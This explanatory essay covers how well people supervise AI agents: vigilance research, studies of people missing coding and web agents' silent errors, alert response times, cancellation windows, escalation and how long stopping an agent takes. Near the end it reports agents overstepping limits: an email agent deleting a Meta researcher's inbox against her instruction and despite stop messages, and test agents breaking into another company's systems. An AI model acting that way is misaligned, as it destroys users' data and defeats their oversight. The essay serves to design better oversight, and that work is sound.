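During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could look for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple version of the job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved one small step around a blank clock face every second. It jumped two steps 12 times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the person watching had to press a key each time. About one movement in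 150 was therefore a signal. Each person watched alone for two hours.

Watchers caught about 84 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 74 percent in the second, 73 percent in the third and 72 percent in the fourth. This fall in detection over time is called the *vigilance decrement*. Most of it came between the first and second half hours, but even in the first, watchers missed about one double jump in six.

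An early explanation was that the work is so dull that attention drifts. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued instead in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. They pointed out that people rate such tasks as demanding and feel more stressed afterwards.

Another explanation separates a person's *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell a signal from a non-signal, from her *criterion*, which is how much evidence she wants before she responds. Someone who has seen few signals comes to expect few, so she wants more evidence and misses more signals. *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (Parasuraman, 1979) found that sensitivity also fell when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

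A shop manager who checks her agent's emails against an instruction she gave last week also relies on memory, unless the notice shows her the instruction. The rarity of mistakes affects both her and a developer who watches an agent's work scroll past all afternoon, but the vigilance decrement probably applies more to the developer, because the manager doesn't watch continuously for hours.

### Rare targets

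Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping everyday objects, a task modelled on screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people stopped searching sooner, although the tools were no harder to see.

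*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that most of the extra misses when targets were rare disappeared if people could correct their previous answer. Its more hopeful interpretation is that people had got into the habit of pressing "no tool" and often realised their mistake a moment too late. Gmail's Undo Send lets people correct the same kind of slip.

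However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder displays, such as X-rays of bags, even when they could change their answers with the correction key. A few seconds' delay helps a person who saw the mistake and pressed the wrong button, but not one who never saw it.

These percentages come from experiments with cluttered pictures, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for emails or code. But as an agent improves and its mistakes become rarer, the person checking it is likely to miss a larger share of them.

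### A coding agent's silent mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find mistakes in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail with a comment exposing the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

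For example, one task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues don't give a comparable rate for visible defects. Participants readily identified those because of the failed check, and they couldn't move on until the check passed. The comparison shows how much the failed check helped, but not how well people notice an obvious mistake unaided.

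The researchers also traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 cases the check was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five cases the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. A person with a cancel button only needs to recognise a defect, and counting recognition as success would raise the success rate to 32 of 71, or 45 percent.

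In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they had fixed it, so asking "Are you sure?" would reveal little about whether they had missed a defect. Programming skill was a better predictor. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

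Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This difference does not show that longer windows would help, because the longer time includes diagnosing and repairing the defect. Participants also set their own pace and handed the work over when they thought the code was right, so a longer deadline would not have given those who missed a defect a reason to continue.

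A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, one correct result is enough to make people relax, and a good agent's results are almost always correct.

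### Checking a web agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Participants supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps and screenshots. In the first study, they ran three tasks at once, one of which was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

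In the third study, a different 12 people each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web. With the standard record of the agent's steps, they judged 73 percent of all answers correctly, taking an average of 233 seconds each. They took an average of 271 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer and 252 seconds to wrongly accept one.

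Those times suggest that a one-minute window is far too short for this kind of checking. But people who missed the error looked for almost as long as those who found it, so even an extra two minutes might have made little difference to them.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent should ask for confirmation during a long task. In its first study, eight people each checked agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and playing a cooking game. In 5 of the 40 trials, they failed to identify an existing error. In two of these, it was arguable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, participants could see that the result was off but couldn't find the step that caused it, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. With a cancel button, they could have stopped the agent in those three cases without knowing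 the cause.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 48 people on simulated tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checkpoints, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds they took when people confirmed only at the end. Averaged over both arrangements, people spent 32 seconds per task confirming results and 22 seconds finding the faulty step. Each confirmation took 38 percent less time with checkpoints, because people had less to look through. Checkpoints reduced task time by about 29 percent when the error came early, but increased it slightly when the error came late.

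The study doesn't report how many errors people overlooked. The model used to place the checkpoints assumes that a person who inspects a result can tell whether it is correct, so it covers when to check but not whether people recognize errors. Also, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to expect one.

Errors were common in the other experiments too. Four of the six tasks in the coding study had a defect, and half the answers in the final web study were wrong. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, as they do when searching pictures, then people supervising a reliable agent will do worse than these participants. But volunteers have little to lose from an error in a made-up task, and one participant in the coding study said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The shop manager also knows her own sale better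 than a volunteer knows an unfamiliar programming task.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people oversee agents on web pages designed to manipulate users, for instance by ticking a consent box in advance. Oversight helped the agents avoid the manipulation, but it also increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention, so a person concentrating on one part of the screen may miss a mistake elsewhere.

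### Interruptions and the errors they leave out

Companies that make agents have far more data than any laboratory, but most of it records what users did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, including how long each *turn* lasts. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

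New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic is assessing its own product, and it also gives other possible reasons for the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

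The interruption rate can't show how many mistakes users miss, because it counts only the times they step in. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 turns and another in 30, and each agent's user interrupts nine of those mistaken turns and no others. Both users have an interruption rate of 9 percent, but the first catches 90 percent of the mistakes and the second catches 30 percent.

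People also often interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. A rising interruption rate might mean that users are noticing more, or that they have become impatient.

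Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent that showed them every action before taking it. People stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they hadn't stated, and help with pages the agent couldn't operate. On ten tasks that everyone did, people were active for about 24 of the 117 seconds a task took. The data don't show when they first noticed a problem.

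One group of participants never intervened. Their agents may have done well, or the participants may have missed small errors or not cared about them. To find out which, somebody has to check the finished work independently, or plant mistakes and count how many participants stop the agent.

### Recognition as a ceiling

However long the window, the share of mistakes that a person cancels can't exceed $r$, the chance that she recognises a mistake when she looks. The web study's averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers they saw with the standard record, which suggests that $r$ is about 54 percent.

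The table multiplies that figure by the 80 percent assumed for the manager earlier and by the share of her responses that arrive within each window, using the invented response times from the first section.

| Window | Responses in time | Mistakes stopped if she recognises 54% | Mistakes stopped if she recognises 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60% | 32% | 48% |
| 90 seconds | 80% | 43% | 64% |
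| 4 minutes | 90% | 49% | 72% |
| 15 minutes | 100% | 54% | 80% |

If the person watching recognises 54 percent of mistakes, lengthening the cancellation window from four minutes to fifteen stops five more of every hundred mistakes. Raising recognition to 80 percent while keeping the four-minute window stops 23 more.

The table makes short windows look better than they are, because a longer window raises $r$ until the manager has enough time to read the email and compare it with her instruction. After that, more time helps only if she uses it, and she has no reason to use it if she is bored or already sure that the email is fine.

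### Ways to raise the ceiling

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several clearer displays as a remedy. In their second study, 12 people judged answers using one of three summaries of the agent's work. People rejected 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The checklist directs attention to the result instead, but it took the longest to use, at 525 seconds per answer compared with about 390 for the other two.

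The comparison was rough because each display came with different tasks. In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display, linked each item to the relevant step, and compared it with the standard record on a balanced set of tasks. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, a difference too small to draw much from with 12 people. The reported averages imply that people rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

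The new display made people faster at finding errors, at 230 seconds instead of 271. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, it also raised average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The green ticks next to the requirements may have contributed, since the display showed one whenever the agent's own record listed a requirement as met. For the shop manager, a tick next to "discount matches instruction" would be worse than no tick if it came from the agent that misread the instruction.

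Participants could search the web, and some redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. The study shows that a tidier summary doesn't reliably improve recognition, though a larger study might find an effect. The automatic check in the coding study had a clearer benefit because it tested the result independently of the agent. A program could similarly compare the percentage in the draft with the one in the manager's instruction, but it would catch only mistakes that someone had thought to test for.

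Another remedy is to announce fewer actions, so that a larger share of the announcements contain a mistake. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 emails, 10 of them wrong. If the manager checks them all and misses 30 percent of the mistakes, the rate Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found for targets in 1 percent of pictures, she catches seven. If a filter shows her only 80 emails, including eight of the wrong ones, mistakes make up 10 percent of what she sees, so she misses 16 percent of them and catches about 6.7.

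She catches about as many mistakes as before while reading less than a tenth as much. She doesn't catch more because the filter missed two of the ten. For her to catch more than seven, the filter would have to find at least nine. Selective announcements therefore reduce how much people have to read, which may also make them more likely to respond, but they raise the number of mistakes caught only if the filter is better at finding mistakes than the person it replaces.

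Good filters are hard to build. Guo and colleagues trained a language model to predict the steps at which people would step in. Their best version found 8 of the 37 such steps in its test data, and half of its 16 predictions were false alarms. Sixteen people who used an agent with this kind of prediction rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than earlier users rated the version without it. These ratings measure satisfaction, which a filter can raise by interrupting people less, even if it lets mistakes through. Because the model learns from the times people stepped in, it also can't learn about the mistakes they missed.

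The evidence for feedback is stronger. Mackworth found that telling watchers about their hits and misses kept their performance up. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and most failed. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback reduced misses, and the benefit carried over to periods when targets were rare. In the coding study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks and then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the program.

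A company could do something similar by repeating the test suggested earlier for timing the manager, in which the agent announces a mistaken email that it will never send, and telling her afterwards whether she caught it. Airports already show screeners false images of weapons in X-rays of bags for this purpose. Planted mistakes would also let the company measure $r$, which it can't do with interruption data. They take up some of the manager's attention, and they have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because catching an email that offers 90 percent off would show only that she notices absurd discounts.

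## How long people take to answer an alert

The people in those experiments were already looking at the agent's work. A shop manager who is serving a customer or at home on a Sunday first has to notice the alert. Her *acknowledgement time* runs from when the system sends the alert until she confirms that she has seen it. It doesn't include the time she then takes to read the email and decide. Researchers and companies have measured similar times for phone notifications, hospital alarms and engineers on call.

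### Phone notifications

When a user is away from the screen, an agent's announcement will usually reach them as a phone notification. *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications* (Pielot, Vradi and Park, 2018) reports on 794,525 notifications logged on the phones of 278 people in Spain, over about four weeks each. The typical participant received 56 a day. The study counted a notification as seen when the phone's owner unlocked it while the notification was pending, checked when they opened the list of notifications, and consumed when they opened the app that sent it.

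Pielot and colleagues also cite two earlier timings. In one study, people who clicked on a notification did so after a median of 30 seconds. A designer who based a window on that median would be ignoring every notification that nobody clicked. In another study, 20 people clicked on 60 percent of their notifications within ten minutes, which gives one point on their response curve, $F = 0.6$.

People see far more notifications than they act on. In the Spanish data, they opened the app for about two-thirds of chat messages, but for only 15 percent of emails and 16 percent of notifications from apps that don't connect people, such as file storage and security apps. They dealt with many in this last group quickly, mostly by removing them. An agent's announcement probably belongs in the same group.

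A low opening rate doesn't prove that people ignore alerts, because they may have read enough in the notification list or handled the matter on another device. But if the manager swipes away her agent's announcement, the agent can't tell whether she thought the email was correct or was just clearing her screen.

The kind of notification made little difference to how soon people opened an app, if they opened it at all. Pielot and colleagues suggest that outside circumstances determine the timing, which fits the earlier point that presence matters most. Between 20 and 35 percent of notifications, depending on the kind, arrived while the phone was unlocked.

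*An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (Pielot, Church and de Oliveira, 2014) followed 15 people for a week and found that they typically viewed notifications within minutes, whether or not their phones were silent. But participants in a study that Chang (2019) cites reported missing about 15 percent of alerts when their phones were silent. If the manager never sees 15 percent of announcements in time to act, her response curve levels off at 0.85.

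### Nurses and monitor alarms

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. Nurses have a much stronger reason to respond than a shop manager does, but most of these alarms need no action.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. They mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room and matched the video to the monitor's records. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, counting only alarms that could signal a life-threatening problem and that sounded while no nurse or doctor was in the room. Besides sounding at the bedside, most alarms texted the nurse the room number and the word "monitor".

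The median response to an alarm took 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on an ordinary ward. A quarter of responses took longer than 14.4 minutes in intensive care and 22.4 minutes on the ward. In intensive care, 87 percent of alarms about a patient's condition needed no action, compared with 99 percent on the ward.

The researchers then counted the same patient's alarms from the previous two hours that had needed no action, and compared response times.

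| Unit, and alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0 to 29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 25.1 min |
| Intensive care, 30 to 79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 26.0 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 33.1 min |
| Ward, 0 to 29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 28.9 min |
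| Ward, 30 to 79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 63.2 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 69.5 min |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median was slightly lower after 80 or more alarms than after fewer than 30, but the 75th percentile more than tripled, so tracking only the median would have missed the slowdown.

The slowdown is consistent with *alert fatigue*, in which people respond more slowly, or stop responding, after many alerts that turned out not to matter. But the study was too small to separate fatigue from workload, and nurses whose patients set off many alarms may have been busier. A nurse who had just checked on a child also had good reason to finish another job before going back. The study covered only weekday daytime hours, and four nurses said they responded faster because of the cameras.

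The same group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. Response times grew by about 15 percent with each hour of a nurse's shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care. However, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses took less than a minute on average to answer the alarms that needed action. That average comes from only about 50 alarms, but it suggests that nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered.

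Nurses can make such predictions because they know their patients. The manager has much less information to judge by if every notification reads "Marketing email scheduled" and shows neither the offer nor her instruction.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten newborns in a Dutch intensive care unit for *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*. When a critical alarm sounded and no nurse was in the room, one entered within 90 seconds only 26 percent of the time. The reported median response time of 55 seconds covers only those alarms, because the study didn't count later entries as responses. The nurses didn't necessarily neglect the other alarms, since they also received them on handheld devices and many lasted only a few seconds.

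Emergency department staff, who work near the monitors, respond sooner. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed two months of alarms from three Swedish departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds, but a quarter of the less severe ones went unconfirmed for almost 15 minutes or longer. More alarms slowed staff only slightly, and the median for less severe ones rose by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour.

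In interviews, the Swedish staff complained that it wasn't clear who was responsible for the alarms. One physician said that when the nurse was away, colleagues might not react because they thought the alarm was somebody else's problem. If an agent announces its emails in a channel shared by six employees, each of them may likewise assume that someone else will respond.

### Alert fatigue from an agent that is usually right

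By design, a cancellation window produces alerts that need no action. If the marketing agent announces every email and one in a hundred is wrong, then 99 percent of its announcements need no action from the manager, the same share as on the children's ward. The last section described how mistakes become harder to recognise when they are rare. The hospital data suggest that people may also take longer to respond to them, so a window that was long enough in the agent's first week may be too short after three months.

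Google's engineers follow the rule that anything that interrupts a person at work or at home should require that person to do something, and that several alerts with one cause should arrive as one. For the shop, that could mean recording routine emails in a list that the manager can read when she likes, and interrupting her only for offers that exceed a certain discount or number of recipients. As with the filter in the last section, mistakes in the emails that don't trigger an alert will go out. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, similarly advises against sending every agent action to a reviewer, which *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* says produces rubber-stamp approvals.

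### On-call engineers

Companies that run online services put engineers *on call*, which means they have to respond to problems at any time during their shift. Monitoring software *pages* the engineer by app, text message or automated phone call, and the engineer presses a button to acknowledge the page. If nobody acknowledges it in time, the system *escalates* by paging somebody else.

Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response targets of 5 minutes for services that users see directly or that are otherwise highly time-critical, and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. The targets follow from how much downtime Google will accept. A service that has to work 99.99 percent of the time can be down for about 13 minutes in a quarter, so a single outage that waits 15 minutes for a response exceeds that limit.

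These are targets agreed between teams, and they are weak evidence of how quickly a person responds who hasn't promised to. Google gives its engineers money or time off for being available outside working hours. Even these engineers can meet a target only if the page reaches them. An engineer who had looked after part of Google's network recalled on a Google podcast that he had three minutes after a page to reach a computer and start fixing the problem, in a new building with terrible phone coverage and Wi-Fi.

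PagerDuty, one of the main paging services, pages the first person immediately and by default waits 30 minutes before it escalates, according to its *Escalation Policy Basics*. Customers can shorten the wait to as little as one minute, or three minutes if several people receive the page at once. incident.io's *Escalation policy best practices* describes about 15 minutes as common for urgent problems, and an example in Datadog's *Escalation Policies* uses 5 minutes.

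Acknowledging a page stops the escalation and any further notifications. It is meant to establish that one person has taken responsibility, which the Swedish emergency departments lacked. PagerDuty warns that paging too many people at once can confuse them about who owns a problem. Acknowledging a page doesn't fix the problem or show that the engineer has understood it.

### Escalation and the length of the window

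Escalation raises the chance that somebody responds, but each unanswered page uses up part of the cancellation window. If the system pages two people in turn, the window has to satisfy

$$w \ge e_1 + e_2 + u$$

Here $w$ is the length of the window, $e_1$ is how long the system waits for the first person before it pages the second, $e_2$ is how long the second person has to acknowledge, and $u$ is the time a person then needs to read the announcement, decide and cancel.

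Suppose the shop's agent pages the manager first and the assistant manager five minutes later, and the assistant manager also has five minutes to answer. Either of them needs four minutes to read the email, compare it with the instruction and cancel.

1. At 2:00 p.m. the agent announces the email and pages the manager, who is with a supplier and doesn't answer.
2. At 2:05 the system pages the assistant manager.
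3. At 2:10, the last moment allowed, he acknowledges.
4. At 2:14 he has had his four minutes.

The window therefore has to be at least 14 minutes. With a ten-minute window, the email would go out just as he opened it. If the shop kept PagerDuty's default 30-minute wait at each step, the window would have to be 64 minutes, and with a 20-minute window the email would go out before the system had paged him.

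Suppose the system pages a second person when the manager hasn't answered within five minutes, and each of them independently answers 70 percent of their pages within five minutes. Someone then answers 91 percent of alerts (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7) within ten minutes. The manager alone might answer 78 percent in that time, because someone who hasn't answered in five minutes is probably away or busy and may still be after ten. If each of them recognises 8 in 10 mistakes, as the manager does in the earlier examples, escalation raises the share of mistakes stopped from 62 to 73 percent.

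The gain is smaller if the two people tend to be away at the same time. If half of the pages the manager misses come when the shop is closed and the assistant manager is also off, the assistant manager can answer only some of the other half, and the total share of pages answered falls to about 80 percent.

The assistant manager may also be slower or less accurate because he didn't give the instruction. According to PagerDuty's *Escalation Policies*, the company's own teams handle this problem by making last week's first person on call the second on call this week, so that the backup still knows the recent history.

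Shortening $e_1$ would shorten the window but disturb the second person more often. If the manager answers 40 percent of pages within one minute and 70 percent within five, escalating after one minute rather than five sends the assistant manager 60 of every 100 pages instead of 30. PagerDuty cautions that very fast escalation doesn't make a service more reliable, adds to the first person's anxiety, and can annoy the second.

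A schedule can save time without this drawback. If nobody is on call at the first step, PagerDuty goes straight to the next step that has somebody on call. Similarly, an agent with the staff schedule can page the assistant manager at 2:00 on the manager's day off, which saves five minutes.

### Nights, weekends and time zones

There is little good public data on how acknowledgement time varies by hour of day. In *What does good incident management look like?*, incident.io reports that engineers take nearly twice as long to start responding at night as during the day. The company, which sells incident management software, measures the time to the first message in the incident's chat channel. This overstates the response time of engineers who start work before posting a message.

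Doubling a window at night would be right only for people who have agreed to be woken, and the manager has not agreed to that.

HiveMQ sells a platform for agents that work on live data, for example from factories. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* gives a default of five minutes for a reply, after which the agent proceeds as if a person had approved. HiveMQ warns that requests made overnight can expire before anyone sees them. It suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or setting a short time limit after which the agent continues.

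The last option gives people the least time to reply when they are least able to. HiveMQ limits it to actions that are acceptable to run without approval, and the agent could take those without waiting at all. For high-impact actions, including messages to customers, HiveMQ recommends that the agent act only after explicit approval.

Large companies can cover the night with people in another time zone, an arrangement called *follow the sun*. Google prefers this for services with enough work to justify it, because night shifts harm health. It requires at least six engineers at each of two sites, while a single site that covers its own nights needs at least eight. *On-Call*, a later Google chapter, quotes the objection that smaller firms have neither the people nor the sites.

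A shop can instead restrict when the agent notifies people. The blog tianpan.co describes a support agent that correctly refunded a duplicate charge at 3:14 a.m. The customer woke to the notification, assumed that somebody had stolen the card details, and reported fraud to the bank. The blog recommends that agents research and draft at any hour but hold anything that needs a person's attention until a reasonable time of day, except in genuine emergencies. Ordinary, testable code does the time-zone arithmetic, and the model only classifies how urgent the action is.

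The same rule suits the person who supervises the agent. If the agent drafts the discount email at 3 a.m., it can wait until 9 a.m. to announce the email and open the cancellation window. If it drafts several emails overnight, it should announce them one after another.

If a window is still open when the shop closes, the clock can stop until it reopens. If the shop is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, a one-hour window that opens at 5:30 p.m. on Friday would close at 9:30 a.m. on Monday. The system needs to know the public holidays and the supervisor's time zone. The time zone needs to be stored as a place rather than as a fixed number of hours from Greenwich, because that number changes with daylight saving time.

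### Starting the clock at acknowledgement

Another option is to start the window only when somebody acknowledges the announcement. For example, the agent pages the manager and holds the email. Once she acknowledges the page, a four-minute window opens, and the agent sends the email at the end unless she cancels.

The agent now waits for the manager to acknowledge the alert, as it would at an approval gate, and then gives her four minutes to cancel the email. The window can be this short because it no longer has to cover the escalation steps and doesn't start until she responds. Correct emails also go out sooner when she is there. If she acknowledges after one minute, the email goes out after five minutes, instead of 14 under the fixed window. If the agent announces the email at 6 p.m. on Friday and she acknowledges at 9 a.m. on Monday, it goes out at 9:04. A fixed window would need to last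 more than 63 hours to give her the same chance to cancel.

But an acknowledgement is weak evidence that someone is ready to decide. A manager woken at night may tap the notification to quiet her phone and go back to sleep. That tap stops the paging and starts the clock, so the wrong offer goes out four minutes later. It would be safer to start the clock when she opens the email, although she could still put the phone down. For a message to 2,000 customers, the agent could page her again if she opens the email and makes no decision, but it would then be asking for her approval instead of giving her time to cancel.

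The agent also needs a rule for when nobody acknowledges the alert. PagerDuty can repeat its escalation steps up to nine times, after which it leaves the problem with the last person and sends no more notifications. An email held that way could wait indefinitely, even after its offer had ended. AWS recommends a time limit, escalation to another reviewer and then a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action. If the garden furniture sale ends on Sunday night, the agent could cancel the email at noon that day and leave the manager a note that it was not sent.

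## Two agent incidents of 2026 in which the stop came late

Stopping an agent can take longer than answering an alert about it. In February 2026, a researcher at Meta watched her agent start deleting her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems and continued for days before that company shut them out.

### Summer Yue's inbox

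Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks.

On 23 February Yue wrote on X that she had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and had then watched it "speedrun" deleting her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in the post, quoted by PC Gamer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports that she repeatedly told the agent to stop before she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer hosting it, and stopped it there.

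Yue said the agent had lost her instruction to confirm first during *context compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's program replaces the older parts with a summary, which in this case left out her instruction.

Accounts of the damage differ. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, reports that more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted by the time she reached the computer.

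Yue's post gives the order of events but no clock times. She clearly noticed the deletions quickly, because she was watching when they began. She also had nothing to read or weigh up, since any deletion broke her instruction. The delay came from sending commands that didn't work and then getting to the right machine.

She had asked the agent to get her approval first, but that instruction existed only in the conversation, and the agent lost it. An instruction to wait ten minutes before each deletion could have been lost in the same way.

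A delay would have protected her if a separate program had held every delete command, regardless of what the model remembered. If a cancel button on her phone had been connected to that program, 10 or 20 seconds would probably have been enough that time. If she could cancel only at the Mac mini, the delay would have had to last long enough for her to run to it, and on a day when she was out, it might have had to last until evening.

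### How long a stop takes

Response time includes the delay between the person's command and the moment the agent stops, and it helps to write that stage separately:

$$T = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the time from the person's command to the agent's last action. If the agent is already acting, the harm grows through all three stages. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second (an invented rate) and its user takes five seconds to notice and decide to stop it. She loses 10 emails before she gives the command. If she loses 200 in all, the agent deleted the other 190 while she was trying to stop it, so a faster reaction would have saved at most 10 emails.

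A stop is often slow because it has to wait in a queue. Many agents read new messages only between steps, so a message that arrives during a step waits until the step ends. The average wait is not simply half the average step, because a message is more likely to arrive during a long step than a short one. If $L$ is the length of a step and the message comes at a random moment, the average wait is

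$$\frac{E[L^2]}{2\,E[L]}$$

where $E$ means the average over all steps. For example, suppose the shop's marketing agent repeats a cycle of nine steps of 2 seconds each and one step of 60 seconds, in which it sends a batch of emails. The average step lasts 7.8 seconds, so a designer might expect a wait of about 4 seconds. But the agent spends 60 of every 78 seconds in the long step, and the formula gives an average wait of 23 seconds. The long step is also the one that does the damage.

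Breaking the long step into shorter ones reduces both the wait and the number of emails that go out before the stop takes effect. The program can also kill a running step, which is quicker but may leave work half done.

During a cancellation window the agent hasn't started the action, so a cancellation doesn't have to wait for the action to finish. But if the agent does other work during the window and doesn't check for cancellations until that work is done, the window can close before it reads the cancellation. The program that runs the countdown should therefore receive the cancellation directly.

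A person can also message an agent from a phone to ask it to stop, but the control that ends the program may exist only on the computer where it runs. Wang and colleagues describe a German man whose Amazon Alexa began playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the noise ended when the police entered his flat and unplugged the device. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had used to direct the agent.

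Finally, the agent may treat the command as ordinary text. If the word "stop" goes into the conversation, the model reads it alongside the task, the emails and its own earlier plans, and may carry on. Wang and colleagues make the same point about prohibitions typed into a prompt, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. A program can avoid this by handling the stop command itself, before it reaches the model. A button is safer than a fixed word, because somebody watching her inbox disappear may type "no, don't" instead.

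Yue's post doesn't explain why her messages failed. The commands may have been waiting behind a long deletion step, or the agent may have read them and continued.

A designer can measure $T_{\text{stop}}$ without recruiting anybody. The agent starts a long, harmless task, such as creating empty files, and the designer presses stop from each device a user might have, including a phone on a mobile network. The time of the last file shows when the agent stopped. The designer needs to repeat the test many times at different points in the task, because the wait depends on which step the agent is in. Weeks of good work on a test inbox do not test the stop unless somebody tries to use it.

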